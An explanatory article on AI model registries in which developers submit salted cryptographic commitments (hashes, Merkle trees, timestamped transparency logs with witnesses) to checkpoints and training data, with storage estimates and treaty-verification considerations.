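# Model registries and cryptographic commitments to checkpoints and training data

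## What a model registry is and why it might hold commitments

A model registry is a record of artificial intelligence (AI) models kept by a registry holder, a body other than the developer. The developer is the company or state that trains the model. Some governments already run registries, and they usually ask developers for a written description of each model. Researchers have also proposed a stricter kind, in which the developer would send the holder a cryptographic commitment for each important file. A commitment is a short value that fixes the file's contents without revealing them. If the developer produced the file years later, the holder could use the commitment to check that it was the original. How developers make a large model determines which files matter and why there are so many.

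### How developers train a large model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step the training program reads a batch of data, measures how badly the model predicts it, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, which presents a method for certifying training runs, write one step as a function:

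f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, d for the batch, and s for the optimizer state, the running values that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight. The output of one step is the input of the next. Anyone who has the weights, the optimizer state, the batch and the code can in principle repeat a step and compare the result.

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to see what training looks like at full scale. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi is an exception. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six of its open models, the largest of which has about 379 billion weights. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, that model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. It trained on 15.1 trillion tokens over 450,000 steps, with a batch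 of 33.6 million tokens at each step.

The team's software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at one moment, about every 250 steps, or roughly 1,800 times over pre-training. The finished weights occupy 758 gigabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume exactly is larger because it must contain the whole training state: the weights at working precision, the optimizer values, the random seeds, the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment, and the position in the data. To limit storage, the team rotated out older checkpoints and kept roughly one in twenty.

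When the prediction error suddenly jumped during the run, the team went back to a saved checkpoint and discarded the steps since. Forty times it went back further than the latest checkpoint, once by 4,217 steps. Near step 200,520, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to an earlier one let it continue. After 210,000 steps, the team changed the mix of data, keeping the weights but discarding the optimizer state. The next stage, mid-training, began from an average of four checkpoints and used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including much longer documents.

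Post-training then prepares a model for particular kinds of work. The K2 Team trained five specialists from the mid-trained model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training favours whatever succeeded. The team merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. A faithful training record of this model would therefore have branches, dead ends and mergers, and whoever drafts a registration rule has to decide which branches it covers.

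Users usually interact with a model through a scaffold, the software that turns it into a working system with prompts, tools, memory, routing and filters. Scaffolds can make a real difference to performance. The K2 Team found that its merged model had weaknesses in agent harnesses (another name for scaffolds) with unfamiliar formats, and it aimed the last round of fine-tuning at such gaps. Because the same weights can amount to rather different systems in different scaffolds, some proposals include registering scaffolds as well.

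### Three meanings of "registry"

Engineers and regulators use the term "model registry" for different things. Inside a company, it is a private catalogue of trained model versions, which developers use to track them and compare training runs. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, used the governmental meaning in its 2024 review of AI regulation: a central database to which developers must submit a model, typically before releasing it to the public. An entry in this database usually covers the model's purpose, its size and some features of the underlying algorithm. Some governments may also ask for test scores, a description of risks or a safety assessment.

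Company catalogues and government lists of models both depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in. A company can edit its own catalogue whenever it likes, and although a government list is harder to edit, it contains the developer's own description of the model, which isn't tied to a particular file. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model without any medical records. An official who doubts this two years later has only the declaration to go on, and the developer can produce any dataset that fits it.

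A registry of commitments holds short values that the developer computes from its dataset and weight files. Nobody can recover the files from these values, so people could learn little from the registry alone about what the industry is building. It becomes useful when somebody has a reason to ask about a particular model and the developer has to produce the file. The two kinds of official registry are easy to combine by adding a commitment to each descriptive entry.

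### Why developers will not simply hand over the files

An overseer, such as a regulator, a court or another state, may want to establish long after the event what a developer trained and on what data. Published documentation is a weak basis for this. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. The average release met 8.9 criteria, and the 27 releases that included the weights but little of the material behind them averaged 5.2. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. A developer with a low score may still have kept excellent records in private. All 41 releases came with public weights, so the audit does not cover models that companies offer only as a service.

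Handing over the files would settle most of these questions. The K2 Team largely did this by publishing 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Commercial developers have strong reasons not to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect competitors who copy a model by collecting its answers. Such companies would lose far more if their weights were stolen, because a thief could use the weights directly. Hostile states have the same fear about each other. Researchers have begun to work on the problem. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers at *AViD Workshop 2026* to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about training and deployment without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure.

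A commitment lets the parties decide later whether to disclose something, while preserving the evidence. For example, an inventor might seal a written design in an envelope and leave it with a notary. The notary does not read the design and the inventor cannot alter it, but if a dispute arises, they can open the envelope and see what the inventor had written by the date it was deposited. A cryptographic commitment does this for a computer file using a hash function, a calculation that reduces a file of any size to a short value.

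Unlike the notary, who has the letter, the registry holder receives only the short value, and the developer keeps the file. This protects the secret even if the holder is careless or hostile. It also means that if the developer loses or destroys the file, nobody can open the commitment.

Developers already use the technique for other purposes. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published hashes of the details of many unpatched software vulnerabilities the model had found, and promised to reveal the details after a fix. Attackers could learn nothing useful from the hashes, and once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that it had written them down by the date of the announcement.

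### The 2026 proposal for AI treaties

Cankaya (2026) explicitly proposes applying this to the making of AI models in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya supposes that the United States, China and other countries want an agreement on more responsible AI development, and lists five rules they might adopt. One would require developers to report AI systems during and after training. All checkpoints "and their intermediate training data" would be "cryptographically committed (not revealed) to at least one independent governing body". The same would apply to scaffolds and everything else developers use to run a model or draw out its abilities.

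A companion rule would forbid anyone to deploy an AI system that is not on an approved list, even inside the developer's own organisation. Approval might depend on passing a standard set of tests, which the parties could revise as testing improves. The list is of little use unless it identifies each system exactly, which a commitment to the weights and scaffold could do. Cankaya considers approving a new model harder than checking whether a deployed system is on the list, because approval takes judgement and the check is mechanical.

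Cankaya insists on committing without revealing because the scheme has to work even if both parties behave as badly as possible. The state under inspection is assumed to work with all its companies to break the rules unnoticed, and the inspecting state is assumed to want to steal weights, code and training data. Cankaya thinks inspectors could learn too little about compliance with rules of this kind from totals, such as the amount of computation that went into a model, so they need evidence about individual computations. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the draft from August 2026, points out that the scheme could serve rival companies as well as superpowers, and also a government agency that wants to enforce its rules without endangering trade secrets.

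Cankaya offers the rules as illustrations and invites readers to correct the draft. Most of the draft covers equipment for checking what runs in a data centre, namely network monitors and sealed auditing rooms. Most of this equipment suits inference (the use of a finished model) better than training. In comments on the forum version, Cankaya called verifying inference and verifying training "different beasts" and suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

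There is a good argument for committing to checkpoints now, even if nobody can yet perform the checks that the commitments would support. Cankaya notes that inspectors can return to stored evidence with better software, so anyone cheating today has to guess what future software will detect. The argument concerns records of network traffic, but it applies equally to checkpoints. Committing now preserves the possibility of later checks, because a developer that waits cannot later prove what its files contained.

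This works only if the files survive. A developer that followed the K2 Team's practice could not open most of its commitments unless it could recompute the missing checkpoints exactly from the ones it kept. Keeping all 1,800 would take about 1.4 petabytes even if each were only the size of the finished weights, without the rest of the training state. Cankaya's wording of the rule leaves open whether "all checkpoints" includes those the developer soon deletes.

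### Four questions about any entry

Suppose a developer registers a checkpoint from step 5,000 of a training run, with one commitment to the training state and another to the data used up to that point. Anyone relying on the entry has to ask whether it can still be changed, whether it is true and complete, and whether it describes the system now running.

An entry is fixed if the developer cannot later swap the file for another that matches the same commitment. Cryptography handles this part well, provided the holder also protects the list of commitments and their arrival dates.

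It is harder to establish that a committed file is genuine, because a developer can commit to a false file just as firmly. It could register a cleaned dataset and train on something else. To detect this, an auditor has to test the files against each other, for instance by repeating some of the training steps. The method Liu and Sharma propose relies on spot checks of this kind. In a test on a model with 2 billion weights, it made training take at most 1.19 times as long. The largest K2-Horizon model has nearly 190 times as many weights, so the result is encouraging about training time but does not show whether the method would work at that size.

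A true entry may still be incomplete. In the pre-training of *K2-Horizon*'s largest model, 222 of the 376 sudden jumps in error occurred on branches that the team later abandoned, and a record of only the final path would omit them. That omission would be harmless, but a developer could also leave out a branch that it had trained on forbidden data and kept. It could also do a whole training run in a data centre that the other side does not know about. When a reader raised this last possibility in a comment on the forum version, Cankaya agreed that tracking chips was a very important problem but treated it as outside the scope of the draft.

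The registered system may not be the one people are using. Developers often serve a compressed version of a model, with the weights rounded to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The K2 Team released 23 such builds of its six models. Each build is a different file from the original weights, so a commitment to the original will not match it. The developer may also modify the scaffold at any time after release without changing the weights.

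## How a commitment fixes a file without revealing it

A developer commits to a file by adding random bytes to it and running the result through a hash function. Using the same function repeatedly also lets the developer prove what one part of a very large file contains, and lets outsiders notice if the holder of a list of commitments edits it.

### Hash functions

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the most widely used, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a single word or all the weights of a model. The same file always gives the same digest. If one bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the digest change in an unpredictable pattern.

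There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest. Two files that do are called a collision. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) points out that SHA-256 must have collisions among 257-bit inputs, because there are twice as many of these inputs as digests. Knowing that a collision exists does not help anyone find it. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision with a realistic amount of computing. The best general method is to hash one file after another until two digests match, which takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 256-bit digest. A machine that made a billion trillion attempts a second would need about 11 billion years.

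Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision-resistant. People trust it because cryptographers have tried for more than two decades to break it and have published successful attacks only on weakened versions. U.Today's *Bitcoin (BTC) Receives Massive Warning as SHA-256 Collision Raises Questions* (2024) described a practical collision for a version with 31 of the 64 steps.

### Adding a salt

The simplest commitment is a digest of the file together with a salt, a string of 32 random bytes that the developer generates for the purpose:

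C = H(salt, file)

The developer sends C to the holder and keeps the salt and the file. To open the commitment, the developer hands over both, and anyone can recompute C from them and compare the result with the original.

A commitment has to be binding, so that the developer cannot open it to a different file, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents. Binding depends on collision resistance, because a developer that could open C as two different files would have found a collision, two inputs with the same digest. The registry's rules also have to fix the length of the salt. Otherwise the developer could move the first few bytes of the file to the end of the salt and present a slightly different file without finding a collision.

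To hide the file, a commitment also relies on the assumption that the digest looks like random bytes to anyone who does not know the salt. Collision resistance does not guarantee this. If SHA-256 were altered to add the first 100 bytes of the input to the end of every digest, collisions would be as hard to find as before, but every commitment would reveal the salt and the beginning of the file. Cryptographers believe the assumption holds for SHA-256, provided the salt is long, random and secret.

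Without a salt, a digest lets anyone who guesses a file's contents confirm the guess. Suppose a developer registers an unsalted digest of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A competitor who obtains the digest can hash likely prompts and look for a match. One graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 digests a second, so the competitor can try a great many variations on familiar phrases. Large files are no safer if they are public, because anyone who suspects that the developer trained on a well-known dataset can download it, hash it once and compare. Unsalted digests also show when two developers have registered the same file.

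With a salt, the competitor also has to guess the 32 random bytes, which have 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The developer must store the salt as carefully as the file, because nobody can open the commitment without it.

### Merkle trees

To check a single commitment to a whole file, an auditor needs every byte of the file. This is awkward for large models, since the auditor may only want to look at a small part. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 810 GB. A Merkle tree lets the developer commit to the whole file with one value and later open any piece of it.

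Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define a tree of this kind and work through an example with seven items. Applied to a file, it begins with the developer cutting the file into seven blocks and hashing each one, which gives seven digests, A to G. These are the leaves. The developer then hashes the digests in pairs, and hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains:

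AB = H(A, B), CD = H(C, D), EF = H(E, F)

ABCD = H(AB, CD), EFG = H(EF, G)

root = H(ABCD, EFG)

The developer registers only the root. If an auditor later asks to see the fourth block, the developer supplies the block and a membership proof made up of the digests C, AB and EFG. The auditor hashes the block to get D, combines it with C to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFG. If the result equals the registered root, the block belongs to the committed file. The check also confirms that the block is fourth, because the auditor has to know at each step whether the supplied digest goes on the left or the right.

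Laurie and colleagues prefix each block with a zero byte and each pair of digests with a one byte before hashing them. Without these markers, a developer could present the digests C and D, side by side, as a 64-byte block of the file, and the proof would succeed.

The saving is large for real weight files. If the developer cuts 810 GB into blocks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes), the tree has about 772,000 leaves. Each level has half as many digests as the one below, so the root is 20 levels above the leaves. A membership proof for one block therefore contains 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If the developer had instead hashed a plain list of the block digests, the auditor would need the whole list, about 25 MB, to check one block. Doubling the file size would double the list but add only one digest to the proof.

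Membership proofs bring back the problem of guessing, because the proof for the fourth block contains C, the digest of the third. If the items in the tree are short documents, the auditor can guess what the neighbouring document says and check the guess against C. Weights can be guessable too. If a developer starts from a public model and retrains only part of it, some blocks stay exactly the same, and an auditor could recognise them from their digests.

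To prevent this, each item needs its own salt, so that its leaf becomes H(saltᵢ, itemᵢ). A single salt for the whole tree would stop protecting the other items once the developer revealed it to open the first one. For the 810 GB file, the salts take up another 25 MB. A developer with billions of documents could compute all the salts from one secret key, using a method that lets it reveal one salt without revealing the others.

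### Putting entries in order and dating them

A developer will register many commitments over a training run, and their order may matter. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the one before:

Eₙ = H(Eₙ₋₁, Cₙ)

If the developer later alters, removes or inserts an entry, every value after that point changes, and anyone who kept the latest value will notice. The chain fixes the order of the entries but does not show when the developer made them. A developer could compute a chain of a thousand entries in one evening and present it as the record of six months' training.

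A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date. The developer sends the file's digest to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that adds the current time and signs the result. A digital signature is a value that only the owner of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), a standard for proving over decades that a file existed, describes how to timestamp many files at once. The owner builds a Merkle tree over the files and requests one timestamp for the root. If the owner later deletes a file, the evidence for the others still holds. This is useful for AI developers because they often discard most of their checkpoints.

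A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but the file may be much older. To show that it is no older than a given day, the developer has to include something nobody could have known before then, such as a random number the registry holder published that morning.

### Public logs and outside witnesses

Chains and timestamps constrain the developer, but the registry holder could still misbehave, for example by deleting an entry to help a favoured company. The web has had a similar problem with certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued them. According to *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), that attack led to the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system in which issuers add their certificates to public, append-only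 logs. Website owners can check these logs for certificates they never requested. The paper proposes similar logs for signatures on openly released AI models.

Each log is a Merkle tree that grows as new entries arrive, and the operator signs each new root. When the operator accepts an entry, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has the receipt can later demand a membership proof, which Laurie and colleagues call an inclusion proof. The receipt is evidence against the operator if it cannot supply the proof.

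An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log now, while a consistency proof shows that the operator has not changed what was there before. Suppose a log had four entries last week, with root ABCD, and has seven today. The operator supplies the digest EFG. Anyone who kept last week's root can compute H(ABCD, EFG) and compare it with today's root. If they match, the first four entries are the same and in the same order. When the old size is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more digests, but never more than 21 in total (672 bytes) for a log with a million entries.

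A registry could publish its whole log in this form, since the commitments reveal nothing about the files. Readers would still learn how many entries each developer makes and when, which might indicate the pace of its research. If this matters, the holder could publish only the roots. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), already provides a general standard for such logs. It covers append-only records of signed statements about software, but the same design can hold statements about other things.

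These proofs don't prevent an operator from keeping two logs, each consistent with its own past, and showing one to the United States and the other to China. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat their auditing methods and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Outside witnesses can close the gap. Under the open specification *tlog witness*, the operator sends every new root, with a consistency proof, to several independent organisations. Each witness checks that the new root is consistent with the last one it saw from that log and, if so, signs the new root with a timestamp. A witness needs little storage because it has to remember only the latest root for each log. The companion specification *tlog cosignature* defines what the signature means and has users require signatures from a quorum, a minimum number of witnesses, before they trust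 an inclusion proof.

The size of the quorum determines how many dishonest witnesses the system can tolerate. If there are n witnesses and users require signatures from q of them, any two groups of q share at least 2q − n members. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, an operator who showed two users different histories would need at least three witnesses to sign both. Honest witnesses will not do this, so the operator would have to corrupt all three. With a quorum of three, it might need to corrupt only one. But a larger quorum also makes the log easier to disrupt. With a quorum of four, the log stalls when two witnesses go offline.

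The two parties must also use the same list of witnesses. If they trust entirely separate groups, the operator can show each group a different history without anyone noticing. A team at Google already runs several witnesses listed on transparency.dev, some of them only for testing, and rival states could run their own.

### How records age

A registry entry may have to serve as reliable evidence in a dispute decades after the developer made it. Gondrom and colleagues wrote their standard for signed records that people have to keep for 30 years or more, long enough for the cryptography to weaken. One of their example policies accepts SHA-1, an older hash function, only until 2010. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest.

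In a registry entry, the hash function binds the developer to a particular file, while signatures show who submitted the entry and when. Either can become insecure before the other. If the signature scheme is broken, an attacker can forge a submission or a timestamp, but the developer still cannot swap the file behind a genuine commitment. The damage is also limited if several parties kept copies of the log from before the break.

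If collisions in a hash function become easy to find, new commitments made with it are no longer binding. Older commitments are safer, because a developer that had already fixed its file would need to find a second file that matches the existing digest, which is usually much harder than finding any two files with the same digest. To claim this protection, the developer has to show that the commitment was made before collisions became easy to find, so its date must remain trustworthy.

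Gondrom and colleagues describe two kinds of renewal. If only the signature on a timestamp is growing weak, the archive obtains a new timestamp that covers the old one. Nobody has to touch the files, and one new timestamp can cover a whole tree of old ones. If the hash function behind the tree is growing weak, someone has to hash every original file again with a stronger function H₂. In simplified form, the new digest is

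h′ = H₂(H₂(file), H₂(old record))

The archive includes the old record when it calculates the new digest, to preserve the old date, and then has the new digest timestamped. It has to finish before the old hash function fails, because after that a match with the old digest would no longer prove that the file is the original.

This second kind of renewal is awkward for a registry of commitments because only the developer has the files, so the holder cannot renew an entry alone. The developer would have to submit a fresh commitment, with a new salt, for each old one. It would gain little by committing to a different file, because when an auditor opened the entry, the file would have to match both commitments, and neither the original nor the substitute would. A developer that wants an entry to lapse has a better chance if it refuses to take part, and one that has deleted a file cannot renew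 its entry at all.

Gondrom and colleagues also warn that an algorithm may have been weak for some time before the weakness became public. They recommend keeping at least two records from the start, with different hash functions and different signature schemes. A registry could ask for one commitment made with SHA-256 and another with SHA-3, which has a different internal design. To swap a file, the developer would have to break both functions at once. However, using two functions weakens secrecy, since a leak in either would expose something about the file.

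Renewing a commitment does not make the file more secret, because anyone may have saved a copy of the old commitment. The risk is modest for large files, since a 32-byte value cannot contain 810 GB of weights and a future attacker could at most confirm guesses about them. A short system prompt would be more exposed because it is easier to guess.

### The December 2026 warning

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, they described the weaknesses as mathematical but did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are designed to withstand quantum computers.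 Two days earlier, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said that a new and valid discovery concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the standard hash functions are safe. The two companies urge everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which replaces public-key encryption and signatures but keeps the existing hash functions. techUK's *NIST publishes Post-Quantum Encryption Standards* explains that one of the NIST standards, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme built from hash functions. A serious weakness in those functions would probably have affected it. This evidence is weakest for collision resistance, which a registry needs for its commitments to be binding, because the designers of SLH-DSA took care that collisions alone would not break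 the scheme.

So the announcement gives a registry good reason to renew timestamps and log signatures that use older public-key schemes, which it can do without the developers' files. It gives no reason to discard existing commitments or hash every file again. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported similar advice for owners of sensitive US government networks, who are to list where they use public-key algorithms and signatures and make sure they can replace them.

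The replacements may also weaken over time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system yet used. In November the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the NIST standards, including ML-DSA, the main one for signatures. The joint statement calls this work unrelated to the newer discovery. iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* quoted the company as saying that the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. The attack is far from practical. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall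 well short of what it needs. Lyubashevsky still recommended considering combinations of schemes based on different mathematics, which seems sensible for a record that has to last until 2050.

An AI developer whose unreleased models find new attacks may be the first to learn that a hash function is failing, and may also be bound by commitments that rely on that function. This strengthens the case for using two hash functions from the start.

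### Committing to a false file

None of these techniques requires anyone to look inside the file. A developer could fill 810 GB with random numbers and register the result as the checkpoint from step 5,000. The commitment would still be binding, the timestamp would be correct, and the witnesses would sign the log. Certificate Transparency has the same limit. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, a log entry doesn't guarantee that a certificate is good, but it lets website owners detect a bad one and hold the issuer accountable.

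If a developer registers random numbers as the checkpoint from step 5,000 and an auditor later asks for that checkpoint, the developer has to produce the random numbers or admit that it cannot open the entry. A careful cheat would register a more plausible file, which an auditor could identify as fake only by testing it against other files.

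## Registering checkpoints while a model is being trained

Testing a checkpoint against other files from the same run is most useful if the developer had to register those files on a schedule, before it knew which ones an auditor would pick. So a registry would ideally collect commitments before the first training step, at intervals during the run, and at the end.

### The timetable of a run

Before training begins, the developer commits to everything that determines how the run will go. An early list comes from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, where Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, included the architecture, the measure of error, the training algorithm and its settings, the random seeds, the starting weights, and a digest of every item of training data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification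 for frontier AI training is possible*, combine these into one value:

h = H(H(specification), root(dataset), root(w₀))

The specification is a machine-readable description of one complete training step, and w₀ stands for the starting weights. A registry should add a salt to each part.

Small projects already do something similar. *AcroMELD* (2026) is a model that recovers fillable fields in PDF forms. Its software computes an identity for each run from the data index, the configuration, the starting checkpoint and the program files, including the list of library versions, and attaches that identity to every checkpoint.

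During the run, the developer registers checkpoints at a fixed interval. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer hashes all the checkpoints from one epoch (a full pass over the data) into a Merkle tree and posts the root. An epoch would be far too long for a large language model, which may see most of its data only once, so an interval of a few hundred or a few thousand steps makes more sense. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add an entry to a hash chain at every step.

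Each entry also has to name the checkpoint it continues from. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their protocol lacks this link, so someone could cheat by committing to segments of one run and submitting the model from another. Their remedy is to check that the final weights of each segment match the starting weights of the next, and that the final weights of the last segment match the submitted model.

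The final seal is an entry that names the finished checkpoint and closes the chain. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' scheme, the auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals the random seed that decides which steps to check. A developer that knew the selection in advance could prepare those steps properly and fake the rest. Ordinary tools can enforce this order. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a randomised study of programs written by language models, the software refused to continue unless the sealed plan was timestamped before the public random number that decided the assignments.

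### Why the commitments must arrive during the run

If the developer submitted every commitment on the last day of training, it could alter the training records first. It could leave out a dataset or a branch, or replace the starting weights to hide that it had begun from another company's model. It would have months to make the false files consistent, and by then it would know which of its choices had become embarrassing or illegal.

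In *OVIG* (2026), a provider trains a model on request and posts the Merkle roots only after training. Posting them late is less risky there because a public description of the task fixes the batches and their order in advance, which leaves the provider little to choose. Developers of large models, by contrast, change their plans during training, as the K2 Team did with its data mix.

Regular deadlines also make it harder to lie about the amount of training. Berghoff describes a developer that reports an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints but trained for much longer, on poisoned data. An auditor can be sure of the number only by repeating the training between those checkpoints. But the extra steps take time, so if the entries have trustworthy dates, the second checkpoint will be recorded late unless the developer has spare chips.

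Deadlines do little against a developer that planned the deception from the start, because it could finish a forbidden run in secret and then register the checkpoints on a believable schedule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a test at the start of training that would help. After the developer commits to its dataset and starting weights, the auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the developer must use them for the first training step. The resulting weights become the first link in the chain. Nobody could have computed them before the auditor chose the items, so a chain that really follows from them must have been computed afterward.

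### What a checkpoint has to contain

To repeat the next step of a run, an auditor needs more than the weights. Most large models train with a version of an algorithm called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Leaving out some corrections, one step is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the error would change with each weight θ, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For *K2-Horizon*, β₁ was 0.9 and β₂ was 0.95, so m mostly reflects the last ten steps or so and v the last twenty. An auditor who had only the weights would have to start both averages at zero and would take a different step, even with the right batch. After 100 steps, less than 1% of either starting value would remain, but the weights would already have diverged from those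 of the original run.

Rounding causes a similar problem. The K2 Team kept a master copy of the weights at four bytes each and computed with two-byte copies. In the two-byte format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in increments of about 0.00012. The learning rate, which roughly limits how far a weight moves in one step, peaked at 0.00014. Many single-step changes would therefore not show up in the two-byte copy. The rest of the training state, such as the random seeds, takes up very little space.

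### Storage and hashing time

A checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights grows from 810 GB to 5.67 TB, or 14 bytes per weight, when it includes the master copy and the two averages, each at four bytes per weight. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, gives a similar figure of 5.29 TB for a model of this size, and 15 TB for a model with a trillion weights. The optimizer state makes up 13.2 TB of that 15 TB. In 2020, Berghoff allowed at most 2 GB per checkpoint, including the hash tree.

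The table applies the K2 Team's schedule for pre-training its largest model to a model with 405 billion weights. The schedule has 450,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved about every 250 steps and one usually kept every 5,000.

| What is stored | Size of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, every 250 steps | 810 GB | 1,800 | 1.46 PB |
| Full training state, every 5,000 steps | 5.67 TB | 90 | 510 TB |
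| Full training state, every 250 steps | 5.67 TB | 1,800 | 10.2 PB |
| Full training state, every step | 5.67 TB | 450,000 | 2,550 PB |
| Commitments in the registry, every 250 steps | 32 bytes | 1,800 | 58 kB |

The registry needs very little storage, even if dates, signatures and descriptions add a few kilobytes to each entry. The developer needs much more, but the cost is affordable if checkpoints are saved every 250 steps. At a dollar per terabyte per month, roughly the price of the cheapest cloud archival storage in recent years, storing 10.2 PB costs about $120,000 a year. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a budget of $100 million for training a model of this size.

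The registry should set its own interval for registering checkpoints, longer than the one at which developers save them. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 100,000 processors should save its state every 1.5 minutes because failures are so frequent. For a trillion-weight model, these saves total more than 14 PB a day, and developers overwrite most of them within hours or days.

Hashing should not slow training much, because large clusters save checkpoints in pieces that can be hashed in parallel. *snaproot* (2026), a service for registering files on a blockchain, computed SHA-256 digests at about 0.8 GB per second on one server, with files of up to 500 MB. In the MLCommons benchmark, 512 processes write the 405-billion-weight checkpoint. At that speed, each could hash its 11 GB in about 14 seconds, while a single process would need about two hours for the full 5.67 TB. A Merkle tree suits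 this arrangement because only the digests have to be brought together. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a scheme for auditing fine-tuning, also splits the numbers into chunks and hashes them in parallel on the training chips.

The work can also continue in the background after training resumes. For comparison, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that saving checkpoints took 0.82% of the training time of Ling-1T, a trillion-weight model, after engineers cut each save from 269 seconds to 30.

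### When an experiment becomes a run

Developers train many small models to choose the settings for a large run. In one such study, the K2 Team tried nine learning rates for each combination of model and batch size. Requiring a full entry for every trial would fill the registry with small runs and slow down research.

Nguyen and colleagues let researchers explore freely and register only the candidates they want verified. For each one, researchers register a blueprint, which is a full description of the planned run. The ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict, including failures. This suits scientists who want a certificate for their result. But a developer bound by a treaty may want to avoid attention, and could describe a large forbidden run as exploration.

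A threshold based on the amount of computation leaves less room for this, but a developer may cross it unexpectedly, when it is too late to make an opening commitment. The training software could instead commit to every job above a much smaller size and send the registry one Merkle root a day for all of them. The developer would open a job's entry only if that job grew past the threshold. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that works partly like this. Engineers submit training jobs, and the platform itself hashes the files and signs the record. So far it handles only classification and regression on tables and images.

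Thresholds also have to count computation across stages. *K2-Horizon*'s largest model uses about 23.6 billion of its weights for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, the first phase of pre-training took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations and the second about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The second phase restarted its step counter at one. If a registry had a threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ operations and treated the phases as separate runs, both would fall below it and the model would not be registered. The opening entry should therefore state how much computation went into the starting weights.

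### Restarts, rollbacks and abandoned branches

Large training runs often stop and restart. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 processors for 54 days and had 419 failures, nearly eight a day, according to MLCommons. If the developer restores the full training state each time, an entry needs only the time and the checkpoint from which the run resumed. But *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), an account of adapting a speech recogniser to three languages, warns that two jobs of 20,000 steps do not generally equal one of 40,000, because a restart can rebuild the optimizer, the random sampler or the data position differently. An entry should therefore list which parts of the state the developer restored and which it rebuilt.

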